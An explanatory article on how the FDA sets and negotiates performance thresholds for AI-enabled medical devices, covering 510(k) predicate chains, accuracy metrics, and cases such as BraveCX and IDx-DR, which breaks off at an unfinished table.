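# How acceptance thresholds for AI components in cleared medical devices get set

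## What are an AI-enabled device, a clearance and an acceptance threshold?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A growing number of these devices contain software that learned its task from examples, such as finding bleeding on head scans or measuring the volume of a tumour. A company usually has to send FDA test results before it may sell such a device, and the test plan should include an acceptance threshold, which is a number the results must reach. For example, the software might have to find at least 80% of the bleeds. FDA calls this threshold an "acceptance criterion". A threshold is a performance goal if it is a fixed value and the study includes no second device for comparison.

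*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding FDA draft guidance, defines a model as "a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction" from new input data. An AI-enabled device has at least one function that depends on such a model, and the AI component is the trained model itself. The model may be a small part of a CT scanner, which is mostly X-ray hardware, or nearly all of a program that sorts scans by urgency. In both cases, a doctor usually decides how to act on the output, so a score for the AI component doesn't measure the performance of the whole device or of the doctor who uses it.

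### Classes and routes to market

FDA sorts about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, as *Classify Your Medical Device* explains. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have the least potential for harm. Their makers follow "general controls", which require them to register with FDA, label the product properly, manufacture it to a set standard and report injuries. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and FDA can add special controls, which apply to only one device type. According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, these can include performance standards, special labelling and data that the maker must supply before sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life, sit inside the body or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury.

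A device's class largely determines its route to market. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA). According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Most Class II devices and some Class I devices need a 510(k), named after a section of the federal device law. The maker argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. To be equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or different technology that the maker shows to be as safe and effective. If FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

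A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in Class III, the class with the most demanding route to market, even if its risk is low. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* traces this default to a 1976 statute. Through a De Novo request, FDA can instead place a new low- or moderate-risk device in Class I or II. That decision creates a device type that later 510(k)s can use.

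This largely explains why so many AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route. Most do jobs that FDA regards as moderate-risk, and a device authorized through De Novo can serve as the predicate for many later ones. FDA also accepts a device without AI as the predicate for one with it, if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Cost is another reason, since every PMA requires clinical evidence and only some 510(k)s do.

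*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 entries on FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) pathway, 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Strictly, only the 21 PMA devices are "FDA-approved", despite the paper's title. Radiology accounts for 1,230 devices (76%), followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. The count covers decisions up to 29 June 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide to the list by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

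FDA warns on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is "not a comprehensive resource". Staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, so they can miss a product whose summary leaves out those terms. FDA also adds older devices late. The trade publication MedTech Dive counted 331 authorisations for 2025 in the March 2026 version of the list, and the September version has 335, so the total is best read as a minimum. Radiology's share is also less certain than it looks, because makers in some specialties may be more likely to mention AI in their summaries.

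### What the software puts out

Because radiology dominates, most of the vocabulary comes from imaging, where FDA regulates software by the kind of output it gives.

A triage flag alerts clinicians to a scan that may be urgent. According to the regulation, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, this type of software does not mark a place on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. A detection mark points to a place on the image. The examples in AGORA's *§ 892.2070 Medical image analyzer*, an unofficial copy of the relevant rule, include lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental radiographs. Diagnostic software characterises what someone has already found. The type described in eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* gives information about a lesion, and the clinician still makes the diagnosis. *From X-Rays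 to AI*, a guide to the US rules on radiological devices, describes most authorised computer-aided detection devices as decision support rather than primary diagnostic tools.

Segmentation software draws the outline of an organ or a tumour, and measurement software reports a quantity such as a length or a volume. Many such products count as automated image processing, which is more common than diagnosis. Carey found in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that this category accounted for 58 of the 211 devices in one FDA update.

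### The metrics, on 100 scans

Suppose that a maker tests bleed-finding software on 100 head scans, 20 of which really show a bleed. The figures are invented.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Software does not flag it | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Both measures suit any yes-or-no output, including a triage flag and a diagnosis of "suspicious" or "not suspicious". A triage flag is also meant to speed up care, so the special controls in FindLaw's *§ 21.892.2080 Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* also cover triage effectiveness, for example how much sooner a clinician opens an urgent scan.

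Underneath the yes or no there is normally a score, and the software flags every scan whose score exceeds a cut-off. Lower the cut-off and it might catch 19 of the 20 bleeds, at the price of 24 false alarms where there were 12. Sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 70%, though nobody has touched the model. (FDA and engineers sometimes call this cut-off a "threshold" as well. It is a setting inside the product, and an acceptance threshold is a pass mark for the product.)

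AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates bleeds from clean scans across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. AUC also equals the share of pairs, each made of one bleed and one clean scan, in which the bleed has the higher score. The 20 bleeds and 80 clean scans make 1,600 pairs, so if the bleed scores higher in 1,488 of them, the AUC is 1,488 ÷ 1,600 = 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because a high AUC doesn't show whether the maker chose a sensible cut-off, it is a weak guide on its own to how a triage flag will behave.

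When software marks where it detects a bleed, scoring needs a rule about location, because a mark on the wrong side of the brain should not count as a detection. If the 20 scans contain 25 separate bleeds and the software marks 21 of them, its sensitivity per bleed is 84%. This figure is naturally reported alongside the number of stray marks per scan, which is 0.3 if the software makes 30 stray marks over 100 scans.

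The usual metric for an outline is Dice overlap, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If an expert's outline of one of the 20 bleeds covers 500 pixels, the software's covers 400, and they share 360, Dice is 2 × 360 ÷ (500 + 400) = 0.80. A tester would typically average this over all 20 bleeds. A software outline of 600 pixels that shared 440 with the expert's would also score 0.80, so Dice does not distinguish drawing too little from drawing too much, a difference that matters a lot when planning radiotherapy.

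For measurements, the tester calculates limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman introduced. The tester subtracts the expert's reading from the software's in every case. The limits are the average difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. Suppose the software measures the width of a fluid-filled space in the brain on all 100 scans, its readings are on average 0.5 mm wider than the expert's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 mm. The limits are then −1.46 mm and +2.46 mm, and if the differences follow a bell curve, about 95 of the 100 should fall between them. The calculation doesn't determine whether an error of 2.46 mm is tolerable, which is a clinical question.

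### Where the right answers come from

Someone had to decide that 20 of the 100 scans showed a bleed. Testers call the answer they take as true the reference standard, which FDA defines as the "best available representative truth" about each case. For some conditions, it can come from a biopsy or a laboratory result. In imaging, it often comes from a panel of experts who look at the same images as the software, and experts miss things and disagree.

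Errors in the panel's answers can directly change the software's score. If the panel overlooked two small bleeds, and both were among the software's 12 "false alarms", then correcting the answers would mean the same software had found 20 of 22 bleeds, a sensitivity of 91%, and its specificity would rise from 85% to 87%. An error in the other direction would have made the software look better than it is.

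Where clinicians supply the reference answers, FDA recommends that makers report how many took part, their qualifications, what data they saw, how they settled disputes and how much their answers varied. It also recommends that the clinicians not see the device's output. Disagreement among clinicians limits how high a threshold can sensibly be set. If two experts' outlines of the same bleed overlap with a Dice score of 0.85, a threshold of 0.95 against either one would require the software to copy that expert's habits.

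### Threshold, observed result and performance in use

"The device has a sensitivity of 90%" can mean three different things, and sales material does not always make clear which.

In its draft guidance, FDA recommends that the study plan state the criteria for success (the acceptance threshold) before the test begins and justify them clinically, using the literature or earlier studies. In the example, the plan might require 80% sensitivity.

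The observed result is what the software scored on the test cases, here 90%. It describes those 100 scans and, with some uncertainty, others like them. FDA generally wants the lower end of the uncertainty range, not just the result itself, to be above the threshold, and with only 20 bleeds it would not be. The result also depends on which cases are counted. Some software rejects poor-quality images before analysing them. If the two missed bleeds were on blurred scans that the software rejected, and the maker excluded all rejected scans, sensitivity would rise to 100% (18 of 18). FDA's remedy is for the maker to report how many cases were excluded and to recalculate as if the software had got all of them wrong.

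Performance in use is how well the device works after testing, on patients who weren't selected for a test. It can be worse even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the test, 18 of 30 flags were real, or 60%. In a hospital where 2% of patients have a bleed, 1,000 scans would include 20 bleeds. The software would flag 18 of them and, at 85% specificity, 147 of the 980 clean scans. Only 11% of its flags would be real, and clinicians may well begin to ignore them.

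Sensitivity and specificity can also decline. FDA lists changes in patient populations, disease patterns and input data among the causes, and notes that users of highly automated devices may be slow to notice the decline. For a 510(k), the agency generally does not require a plan for monitoring performance after sale unless a special control for that device type requires one. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but users may not recognize a gradual fall in sensitivity, for example from 90% to 75%, as any of these.

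There is little public evidence from practice. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI-enabled device on the market by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies that measured patient outcomes, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search would miss a maker's private monitoring or a hospital's unpublished audit, so some people may know more than the count suggests. Patient outcomes are also a harder test than accuracy in use, because a device can keep finding 90% of bleeds without helping patients live longer.

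## How does comparison with an older device set the bar for a new one?

The 510(k) statute sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the bar depends on which older device the maker picks as its predicate and how closely FDA requires the new device to match it.

### The decision, step by step

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), written for device makers and agency reviewers, uses a flowchart to lay out the decision on whether a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. For example, a company with new software that flags bleeds on head scans might name an older triage program as its predicate.

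Decision 1 is whether the predicate is legally on the market. A device qualifies if it was on sale before 28 May 1976 and needs no premarket approval (PMA), if FDA has reclassified it from Class III to a lower class, or if FDA has already found it equivalent to another device. It need not be recent or especially good. The law excludes a predicate only if FDA took it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated, so a product that its maker withdrew can still serve as one.

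Decision 2 is whether the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. FDA distinguishes this from the indications for use, which name the disease and the patients. Indications can differ while the intended use stays the same. For example, one metal plate may be for fractures at the end of a long bone and another for fractures in the middle, but both hold broken bones together. FDA looks more closely at some changes, such as a move from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children or from hospital to home. The maker also can't take the intended use from one older device and the technology from another with a different use, which FDA calls a "split predicate".

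At Decision 3, FDA compares the devices' technology, including materials, design, energy source and software. If it is the same, the flowchart leads straight to a finding of equivalence, though FDA notes that very few submissions rely on descriptions alone. This route also fits AI badly. *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, an opinion piece in Applied Radiology, argues that two models trained on different data will never share the same weights or layers, so comparing their designs cannot establish equivalence. If FDA accepts that, the answer at Decision 3 is always "no" for such models, and the decision depends mainly on test data.

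At Decision 4, FDA decides whether the differences between the new device and its predicate raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness", meaning questions that did not apply to the predicate and that pose a significant concern. FDA gives the example of a tool for dissecting embryos. If the old tool is mechanical and the new one uses a laser, FDA has to ask what the heat does to the embryo, which was not a concern with the old tool. The new tool therefore fails this step and needs a PMA or a De Novo. The bleed-finding software probably passes, because the main questions of how many bleeds it misses and how many false alarms it raises also applied to the older program. FDA rarely refuses a device at this step.

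FDA normally considers performance numbers only at Decision 5. In part 5a, it decides whether the maker's test methods are acceptable, and in part 5b, whether the data show equivalence. An acceptance threshold written into the study plan most naturally belongs in 5a, and the observed result in 5b. FDA illustrates both parts with a blood glucose meter. The maker compares the new meter's readings with those of an accurate laboratory instrument, and the new meter passes if its errors are equivalent to the predicate's errors against such an instrument.

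The guidance sets no general limit on how much worse the new meter can be and still count as equivalent. FDA calls the level of data "product specific" and refers makers to the guidance and special controls for their type of device. The law also lets FDA request only the minimum information about technological differences needed to support a finding of equivalence. In 2014, FDA's main device review office was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10% of its 510(k)s. If FDA refuses a device because the data are weak, the maker can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

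### As safe as the predicate, or safe enough?

FDA calls the 510(k) standard "comparative", in contrast to the independent proof that a PMA requires. If the older bleed-finding program catches 70% of bleeds and the new one does too, the new program has matched its predicate. The comparison gives FDA no reason to ask whether a hospital should rely on software that misses three bleeds in ten. Conversely, a program that catches 85% might be useful in a hospital with no night-time radiologist, yet fail against a predicate that catches 95%.

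The Supreme Court distinguished equivalence from safety in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed, and she sued Medtronic over the wire that connected it to her heart. Medtronic had brought the wire to market through a 510(k) in 1982 and argued that federal regulation shielded it from her state-law claims. The Court disagreed, partly because the 510(k) process dealt with equivalence and FDA had never formally reviewed the wire's design for safety. Congress added the phrase "as safe and effective" to the statute in 1990, after the wire was cleared, but 510(k) review is still a comparison with an older device.

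FDA later asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to examine the 510(k) route. In its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, the institute's committee concluded that FDA could not turn a process based on equivalence into a real assessment of safety and effectiveness. One reason was that nobody had systematically assessed many of the devices at the start of the chains. The committee recommended replacing the route but did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe. FDA kept the route and issued the 2014 guidance instead.

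### A real comparison: BraveCX

BraveCX, from the London company Bering, flags adult chest X-rays that may show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). FDA cleared it in November 2023. Its predicate was Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which FDA had cleared two years earlier for the same two conditions. The figures below come from the public summary that Bering wrote and FDA published, which compares the two devices. Innolitics also reproduces the summary in full. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

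| | BraveCX | Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion: AUC | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| Effusion: sensitivity | 92.6% (90.7–94.3) | 89.9% (86.7–93.0) |
| Effusion: specificity | 98.1% (97.3–98.7) | 93.5% (91.1–95.9) |
| Pneumothorax: AUC | 0.972 | 0.963 |
| Pneumothorax: sensitivity | 93.4% (92.2–94.4) | 88.9% (85.6–92.2) |
| Pneumothorax: specificity | 97.3% (96.5–97.9) | 90.5% (88.2–92.8) |

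BraveCX has the higher figure in every row, but the two devices were tested on different sets of X-rays. Bering used images from three American collections, held by a Boston hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Stanford. Lunit had used NIH images and a set from several institutions in India, according to Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage*. If Lunit's images were harder to read, its software could be as good as Bering's and still score lower.

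Bering's own results show how much the choice of images matters. The company had earlier tested BraveCX on X-rays from 14 hospital sites in and around Glasgow, drawn at random from the same collection as its training images but from different patients. It caught only 82% of effusions, about ten points fewer than on the American images, while the gap between the two products in the table is less than three points. Compared with the predicate's 89.9%, the Glasgow result would have made BraveCX look clearly worse.

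The Glasgow result still passed, because Bering measured it against fixed values. The company's "prespecified target performance" was an AUC whose confidence interval lay above 0.95, with sensitivity and specificity above 80%. For the American test, the summary reports lower bounds above 85% for both sensitivity and specificity but doesn't describe that figure as prespecified. The summary gives no margin by which BraveCX could fall short of its predicate. So although the legal standard was comparative, the only acceptance thresholds in the document are performance goals, and the comparison with Lunit appears as supporting evidence.

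Some of the summary's numbers should be read with caution. It gives the AUC for effusions as between 0.9885 and 0.9887, a range 0.0002 wide. For a test with 867 effusions among 2,509 images, a standard formula gives a range of about 0.01, which is about fifty times wider. The summary also gives two different notification times for the predicate, 14.66 seconds and about 20 seconds. Neither problem changes the overall picture, but both appear in the published record of a successful clearance.

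### Where the chains lead

The older device that a maker compares its product with, called the predicate, was usually cleared by comparison itself. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list for 2024. Of the 159 that came through a 510(k), 155 had a predicate that the researchers could identify. These devices cited 141 different predicates, of which 137 had also come through a 510(k) and four were De Novo devices.

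Fifty of the 141 predicates (35%) were not AI-enabled. The study's count of predicates cited more than once implies that about 53 of the 155 devices (34%) used a device without AI as their main predicate. The researchers traced each device back only one step, so the share of chains that include a device without AI could be considerably higher. But they counted a predicate as AI-enabled only if it was on FDA's list, which is incomplete, so some of the fifty may contain AI. They describe the pattern as similar to the one that Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found for 2019 to 2021 in a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

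*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the chains of comparison behind 98 radiology devices that perform triage, detection or diagnosis back to the start. All 67 triage devices descend from a single De Novo, Viz.AI's software for spotting blocked arteries in the brain. Lunit's chest X-ray software belongs to that product category and was cleared within the period the study covered, so BraveCX presumably descends from Viz.AI's software too.

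The 25 devices that diagnose, or both detect and diagnose, trace back to two De Novo devices, and the differences between devices and their predicates are larger here. Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, cited OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones, and later breast products cited Transpara. EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound, cited a product for breast ultrasound. Youssef and colleagues connect such cases with "predicate creep", in which each comparison is acceptable but the last device in the chain does something quite different from the first. In a separate count, Innolitics found 85 devices whose predicate was for a different region of the body.

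FDA's rules allow a new device to be compared with an older one, its predicate, that does a different job, because the agency can define a device type broadly enough to include both. But the new device's threshold then has to come from somewhere other than the predicate. Sensitivity for fractures, for example, is no guide to how many breast cancers a program should find, because the diseases, the images and the consequences of a miss are all different.

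### How small losses add up

Comparison can let performance decline along a chain of devices, even when they all do the same job. Suppose the original bleed-finding program has a sensitivity of 90%, and FDA would accept any new device no more than 5 points below its predicate. This margin is hypothetical because the 2014 guidance doesn't contain one.

| Generation | Sensitivity | Within 5 points of its predicate? | Meets a fixed goal of 80%? |
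|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | Yes |
| First | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 75% | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 70% | Yes | No |

After four generations, a device with 70% sensitivity is on the market, even though each comparison was sound by itself. The original program would miss 100 of 1,000 patients with a bleed, and the device four generations later would miss 300. The median predicate in the 2024 study was 2.2 years old when a maker cited it, so four generations could pass in about nine years.

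This is a worst case. If FDA required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within the margin, a device that was truly 5 points worse would pass only about one time in 40. But a device 2 points worse would usually pass a large enough test, and ten such steps would add up to a 20-point drop. Makers also have commercial reasons to improve on older products, and BraveCX at least reported better figures than its predicate. The two lineage studies did not compare accuracy from one generation to the next, so they don't show whether accuracy has fallen along real chains of devices.

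A fixed performance goal stops the drift because it stays the same when the predicate changes. With a goal of 80%, the third-generation device fails and cannot become the predicate for a fourth. The summary for BraveCX lists "ROC AUC > 0.95" under both products, which suggests that the predicate had to meet the same minimum. Special controls can have a similar effect because they apply to every device of a type, whatever its predicate.

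An 80% goal allows performance to fall from 90% to 80%, so it sets a minimum but doesn't preserve the standard that the best devices have already reached. How strict the goal is also depends on how hard the test is. If each maker can choose its own images, the cases can get easier while the goal stays at 80%. The ten-point difference between BraveCX's two tests suggests how much the choice of images can change a score. A stricter system would test the old and new software on the same scans and also require a fixed minimum score.

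### The case for the route

In the 2014 guidance, FDA argues that comparison does account for safety because it relies partly on FDA's earlier finding of "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness for the predicate. A device that matches the predicate, on this argument, inherits that assurance. The more the two devices differ, the more evidence FDA wants. If reports of harm accumulate for a technology, FDA can ask later applicants for more data, which can raise the bar over time. Expectations also come from FDA guidance. By its own count, FDA issued more than 100 final guidance documents between 2009 and 2023, some for particular types of device.

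The industry defends comparison with an older device mainly as a way to avoid waste. Innolitics' *The De Novo Pays the Toll* (2026) uses the example of IDx-DR, an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. To win its De Novo in 2018, its maker enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. In 2022 and 2023, two competitors obtained clearance for updated algorithms by running them on old data, without enrolling new patients. Innolitics, which advises companies on such submissions, writes that this "is not a loophole." On this view, the first company has to show that software can do the job safely, and later companies need only show that their software does it as well as the first.

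Comparing a new device with an older one makes sense because repeating a 900-patient trial for every update would slow down improvements. Stored images with reliable answers can also be a fair test of new software, provided that the maker has not tuned the software to them. The case for comparison is strongest when the predicate had a demanding trial and the new device does the same job on similar patients. It is much weaker for a mammography program whose chain of predicates begins with fracture software, because the assurance FDA found for that software has little to do with breast cancer. A shared predicate also does not make two products interchangeable. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that characterises deposits in the coronary arteries, notes that clearance does not establish that two current devices would give comparable measurements, or that patients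 benefit.

### The 2023 draft on choosing predicates

FDA has tried for years to improve the choice of predicates. It began re-evaluating the 510(k) route in 2009 in response to safety concerns and industry complaints that the process was unpredictable (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Evaluating Substantial Equivalence in 510(k) Submissions*, 2014). In 2018 it proposed phasing out older predicates in favour of more modern ones (Davenport, Kuhn and Leiser, *Concerns For 510(k) Sponsors After FDA Proposes Major Shift*, 2023).

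A draft guidance followed in September 2023. Covington's *FDA Proposes Significant Shift to 510(k) Process in Draft Guidance* (2023) lists the draft's four recommendations for a predicate. The predicate should be a device that FDA cleared using well-established test methods. Reports from use should show that it still meets or exceeds expectations for safety and performance. It should have no unresolved safety problems in its design or use, and no recall linked to its design. Makers would explain in the 510(k) how they had applied these recommendations.

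FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) is not yet in effect, and FDA's page for it is labelled "Not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA device centre's plan for the year to September 2026, lists the topic under "Under Construction". The topic is not on the A-list, which FDA describes as its priorities for publication that year, or on the B-list of documents to publish if resources allow. The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is on the B-list.

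Final adoption of the four recommendations would probably change less for AI than for older kinds of device. AI-enabled products already tend to cite recent predicates, so age is seldom the problem. Barring predicates with design-related recalls could matter more, because a fault in one product would be less likely to carry over into later comparisons. But none of the recommendations limits how far a new device's sensitivity may fall below its predicate's, so sensitivity could still drop a few points with each new device in a chain, even if every predicate were recent and free of recalls.

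## Who chooses the number?

The maker usually proposes the acceptance threshold, and FDA decides whether to accept it. Comparison with a predicate device doesn't set a minimum, and few regulations do, so the maker and the agency settle most thresholds between themselves, largely in private.

### From proposal to acceptance

Long before the company in the head-scan example applies to FDA, its engineers have to decide how well its software should flag bleeds. FDA's quality rules require this as part of design controls, under which the maker writes down what the device must do, tests the finished design against those requirements and keeps the records. Since February 2026 the rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires test plans to include acceptance criteria. Neither the rules nor the standard sets a value. The company might pick 80% sensitivity because radiologists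 do about that well, because a competitor's public summary reports 85%, or because its prototype already scores 88% and 80% looks easy to meet. A threshold picked to suit the prototype would formally satisfy the rules, so FDA has to ask for a clinical reason.

The company can use the Q-Submission Program, FDA's system for questions ahead of an application, to show the agency its plan before it runs the study. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA recommends early talks, especially when a company uses new technology or a new validation method. The company sends the proposed study with specific questions, and FDA replies in writing and often in a meeting. The advice doesn't bind the agency or the company, and FDA doesn't publish it. The company could ignore a suggestion to raise the threshold from 75% to 80%, but few companies would pay for a study that the reviewers have already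 described as too weak.

Once a 510(k) is submitted, reviewers can put it on hold and ask for more evidence, such as a clinical justification for the threshold, an analysis against a stricter one, or new data. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) covers one product code, a label that groups similar devices, for software that detects or diagnoses disease on images. According to FDA, every 510(k) it cleared under that code over several years had been put on hold, each time partly because of the maker's test methods or results. Many of the makers had won authorisation for similar software before. FDA didn't say how often it objected to the threshold itself rather than, for example, the choice of scans, so its account shows that reviewers contest performance evidence but not how often they push thresholds up.

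In April 2026, FDA refused a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology. According to FDA's notice (2025), granting the petition would have let a maker with an earlier clearance sell further triage, detection or diagnostic software without a new 510(k) if it had a plan to monitor the product after sale. The maker would then have both chosen the threshold and judged whether it was good enough. FDA answered that one clearance doesn't show that a company is proficient in the processes another device would need.

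In arguing for a number, the two sides can draw on sources of very different authority.

| Source | Does it bind the maker? | What it typically offers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, including special controls | Yes | Tests the maker must run, occasionally minimum results |
| FDA guidance | No, other approaches are allowed | Study designs and metrics |
| Public summaries of earlier devices | No | Results that FDA has already accepted |
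| Published studies | No | How accurately clinicians do the same job |
| Expert opinion, including advisory panels | No | How much harm a miss or a false alarm does |

### Regulations with numbers and regulations without

When FDA puts a number in a special control, the maker cannot negotiate it. The clearest example is the continuous glucose monitor, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar and which need not contain AI. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) set eleven accuracy requirements for adults in the regulation for this type, 21 CFR 862.1355. The type began with a De Novo for Dexcom's G6 monitor in March 2018. Testers compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood collected at the same time, and seven of the requirements specify what share of readings must be close to the laboratory values.

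| Monitor's reading | Distance from the laboratory value | Share of readings must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | Within 15% | 70% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | Within 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 40% | 99% |
| Whole range | Within 20% | 87% |

Two more requirements forbid the worst errors. No reading may be below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. The second error could lead someone whose sugar is already dangerously low to take insulin. The remaining two requirements allow at most 1% of readings to show glucose rising when it is falling fast, and at most 1% to show it falling when it is rising fast.

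The regulation applies each percentage in the table to the lower end of the uncertainty range (a one-sided 95% bound), so the observed percentage has to be higher than the one in the table. In a study with 500 independent readings below 70 mg/dL, a monitor would fail with 87% of them within 15 mg/dL but pass with 88%, which gives a lower bound of about 85.6%. Readings from the same person are not independent, so a real study would need more readings. A monitor that fails falls outside the device type and into Class III, however well it compares with its predicate.

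Even here, some requirements depend on judgement. Accuracy in children must be "similar" to accuracy in adults, and performance when a drug or food interferes with the sensor must be "clinically acceptable", but FDA gives no figure for either. FDA also doesn't explain in its order why it chose 85% rather than, say, 90%.

The special controls for radiology software require testing without setting a pass mark. For triage software (21 CFR 892.2080), the maker must define its test protocol in advance and show "effective triage", but the regulation doesn't specify how much sooner a clinician has to open an urgent scan. It also requires enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each, again with no minimum for any group.

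The maker of detection software (21 CFR 892.2070) must show that the people reading the images perform better with the device than without it. This is a threshold of a kind, but the regulation doesn't specify how large the improvement must be, and a large enough study could establish one too small to matter to patients.

Software that flags possible heart conditions is one of the newest device types in the regulations. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that FDA's order took effect on 11 September 2026, although the classification had applied since August 2023. The classification began with Viz HCM, which, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, looks for signs of an abnormally thick heart muscle in electrocardiograms. FDA's definition covers only software that suggests a patient may have one particular condition and need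 follow-up. The output is not meant to be of diagnostic quality, and the software may not look for irregular heart rhythms. The definition contains no accuracy figure, but it affects what threshold is reasonable, because more errors are tolerable in a prompt for an ultrasound than in a diagnosis.

The three-year delay is not unusual. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) took effect in June 2026, but the classification dated from February 2023. In the meantime, a competitor has to look for the special controls in the De Novo decision.

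FDA hasn't given a general explanation of why it sets numbers for glucose monitors but not for triage software, but the reference standard is probably a large part of it. Laboratories can measure glucose by a method traceable to an international reference, so 85% means much the same in any well-run study. A sensitivity of 85% on chest X-rays depends heavily on which X-rays the maker picked, as the ten-point gap between BraveCX's two tests showed. The triage regulation also covers conditions ranging from brain bleeds to collapsed lungs, and one minimum would suit few of them. That problem looks easier to solve than the first, since FDA could set a separate minimum for each disease, much as it did for each range of glucose.

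### Where the 0.95 is written down

Some triage products, including BraveCX, have aimed for an AUC above 0.95. The triage regulation doesn't contain that figure, and no FDA guidance appears to either. The closest thing to a written rule is a sentence in *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, which describes devices under the two triage product codes as having "established high sensitivity and specificity with 95% AUC". The sentence is loosely worded and describes earlier products rather than setting a requirement.

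FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends that makers of detection software describe what happens to a patient after a missed finding or a false mark, which can help justify a threshold. But the guidance excludes triage software and advises makers of that software to contact the agency. A newcomer therefore has to learn about the 0.95 threshold from competitors' summaries, a consultant or FDA staff.

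Even though the 0.95 figure is unwritten, a company that proposed 0.90 would have to explain why its product should be allowed to separate cases less well than those already on sale. But nobody has had to defend 0.95 in public, or to say whether it makes as much sense for a collapsed lung as for a brain bleed. Similarly, RAPS reports that FDA often asks for at least half of the test data to come from the United States, although this does not appear to be a regulatory requirement and no guidance explicitly includes it.

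### IDx-DR: one threshold in detail

IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, received De Novo authorization in April 2018 and has an unusually full public record. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The software analyses two photographs of each eye and reports to a primary care clinic whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. No doctor checks the images, so a patient whose disease the software misses may go home reassured.

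*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the IDx-funded study behind the decision. The study enrolled 900 patients with diabetes and no known retinopathy between January and July 2017. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin, who did not see the software's output, graded the photographs by majority vote to set the reference standard. An outside firm locked the software before the study and prevented IDx from accessing the software or the results. Partway through, as the protocol allowed, the sites began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough people with disease.

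The trial's formal test used lower thresholds, given in the paper's statistical section, than the 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity that people usually cite. The higher figures also appear in the paper and in FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
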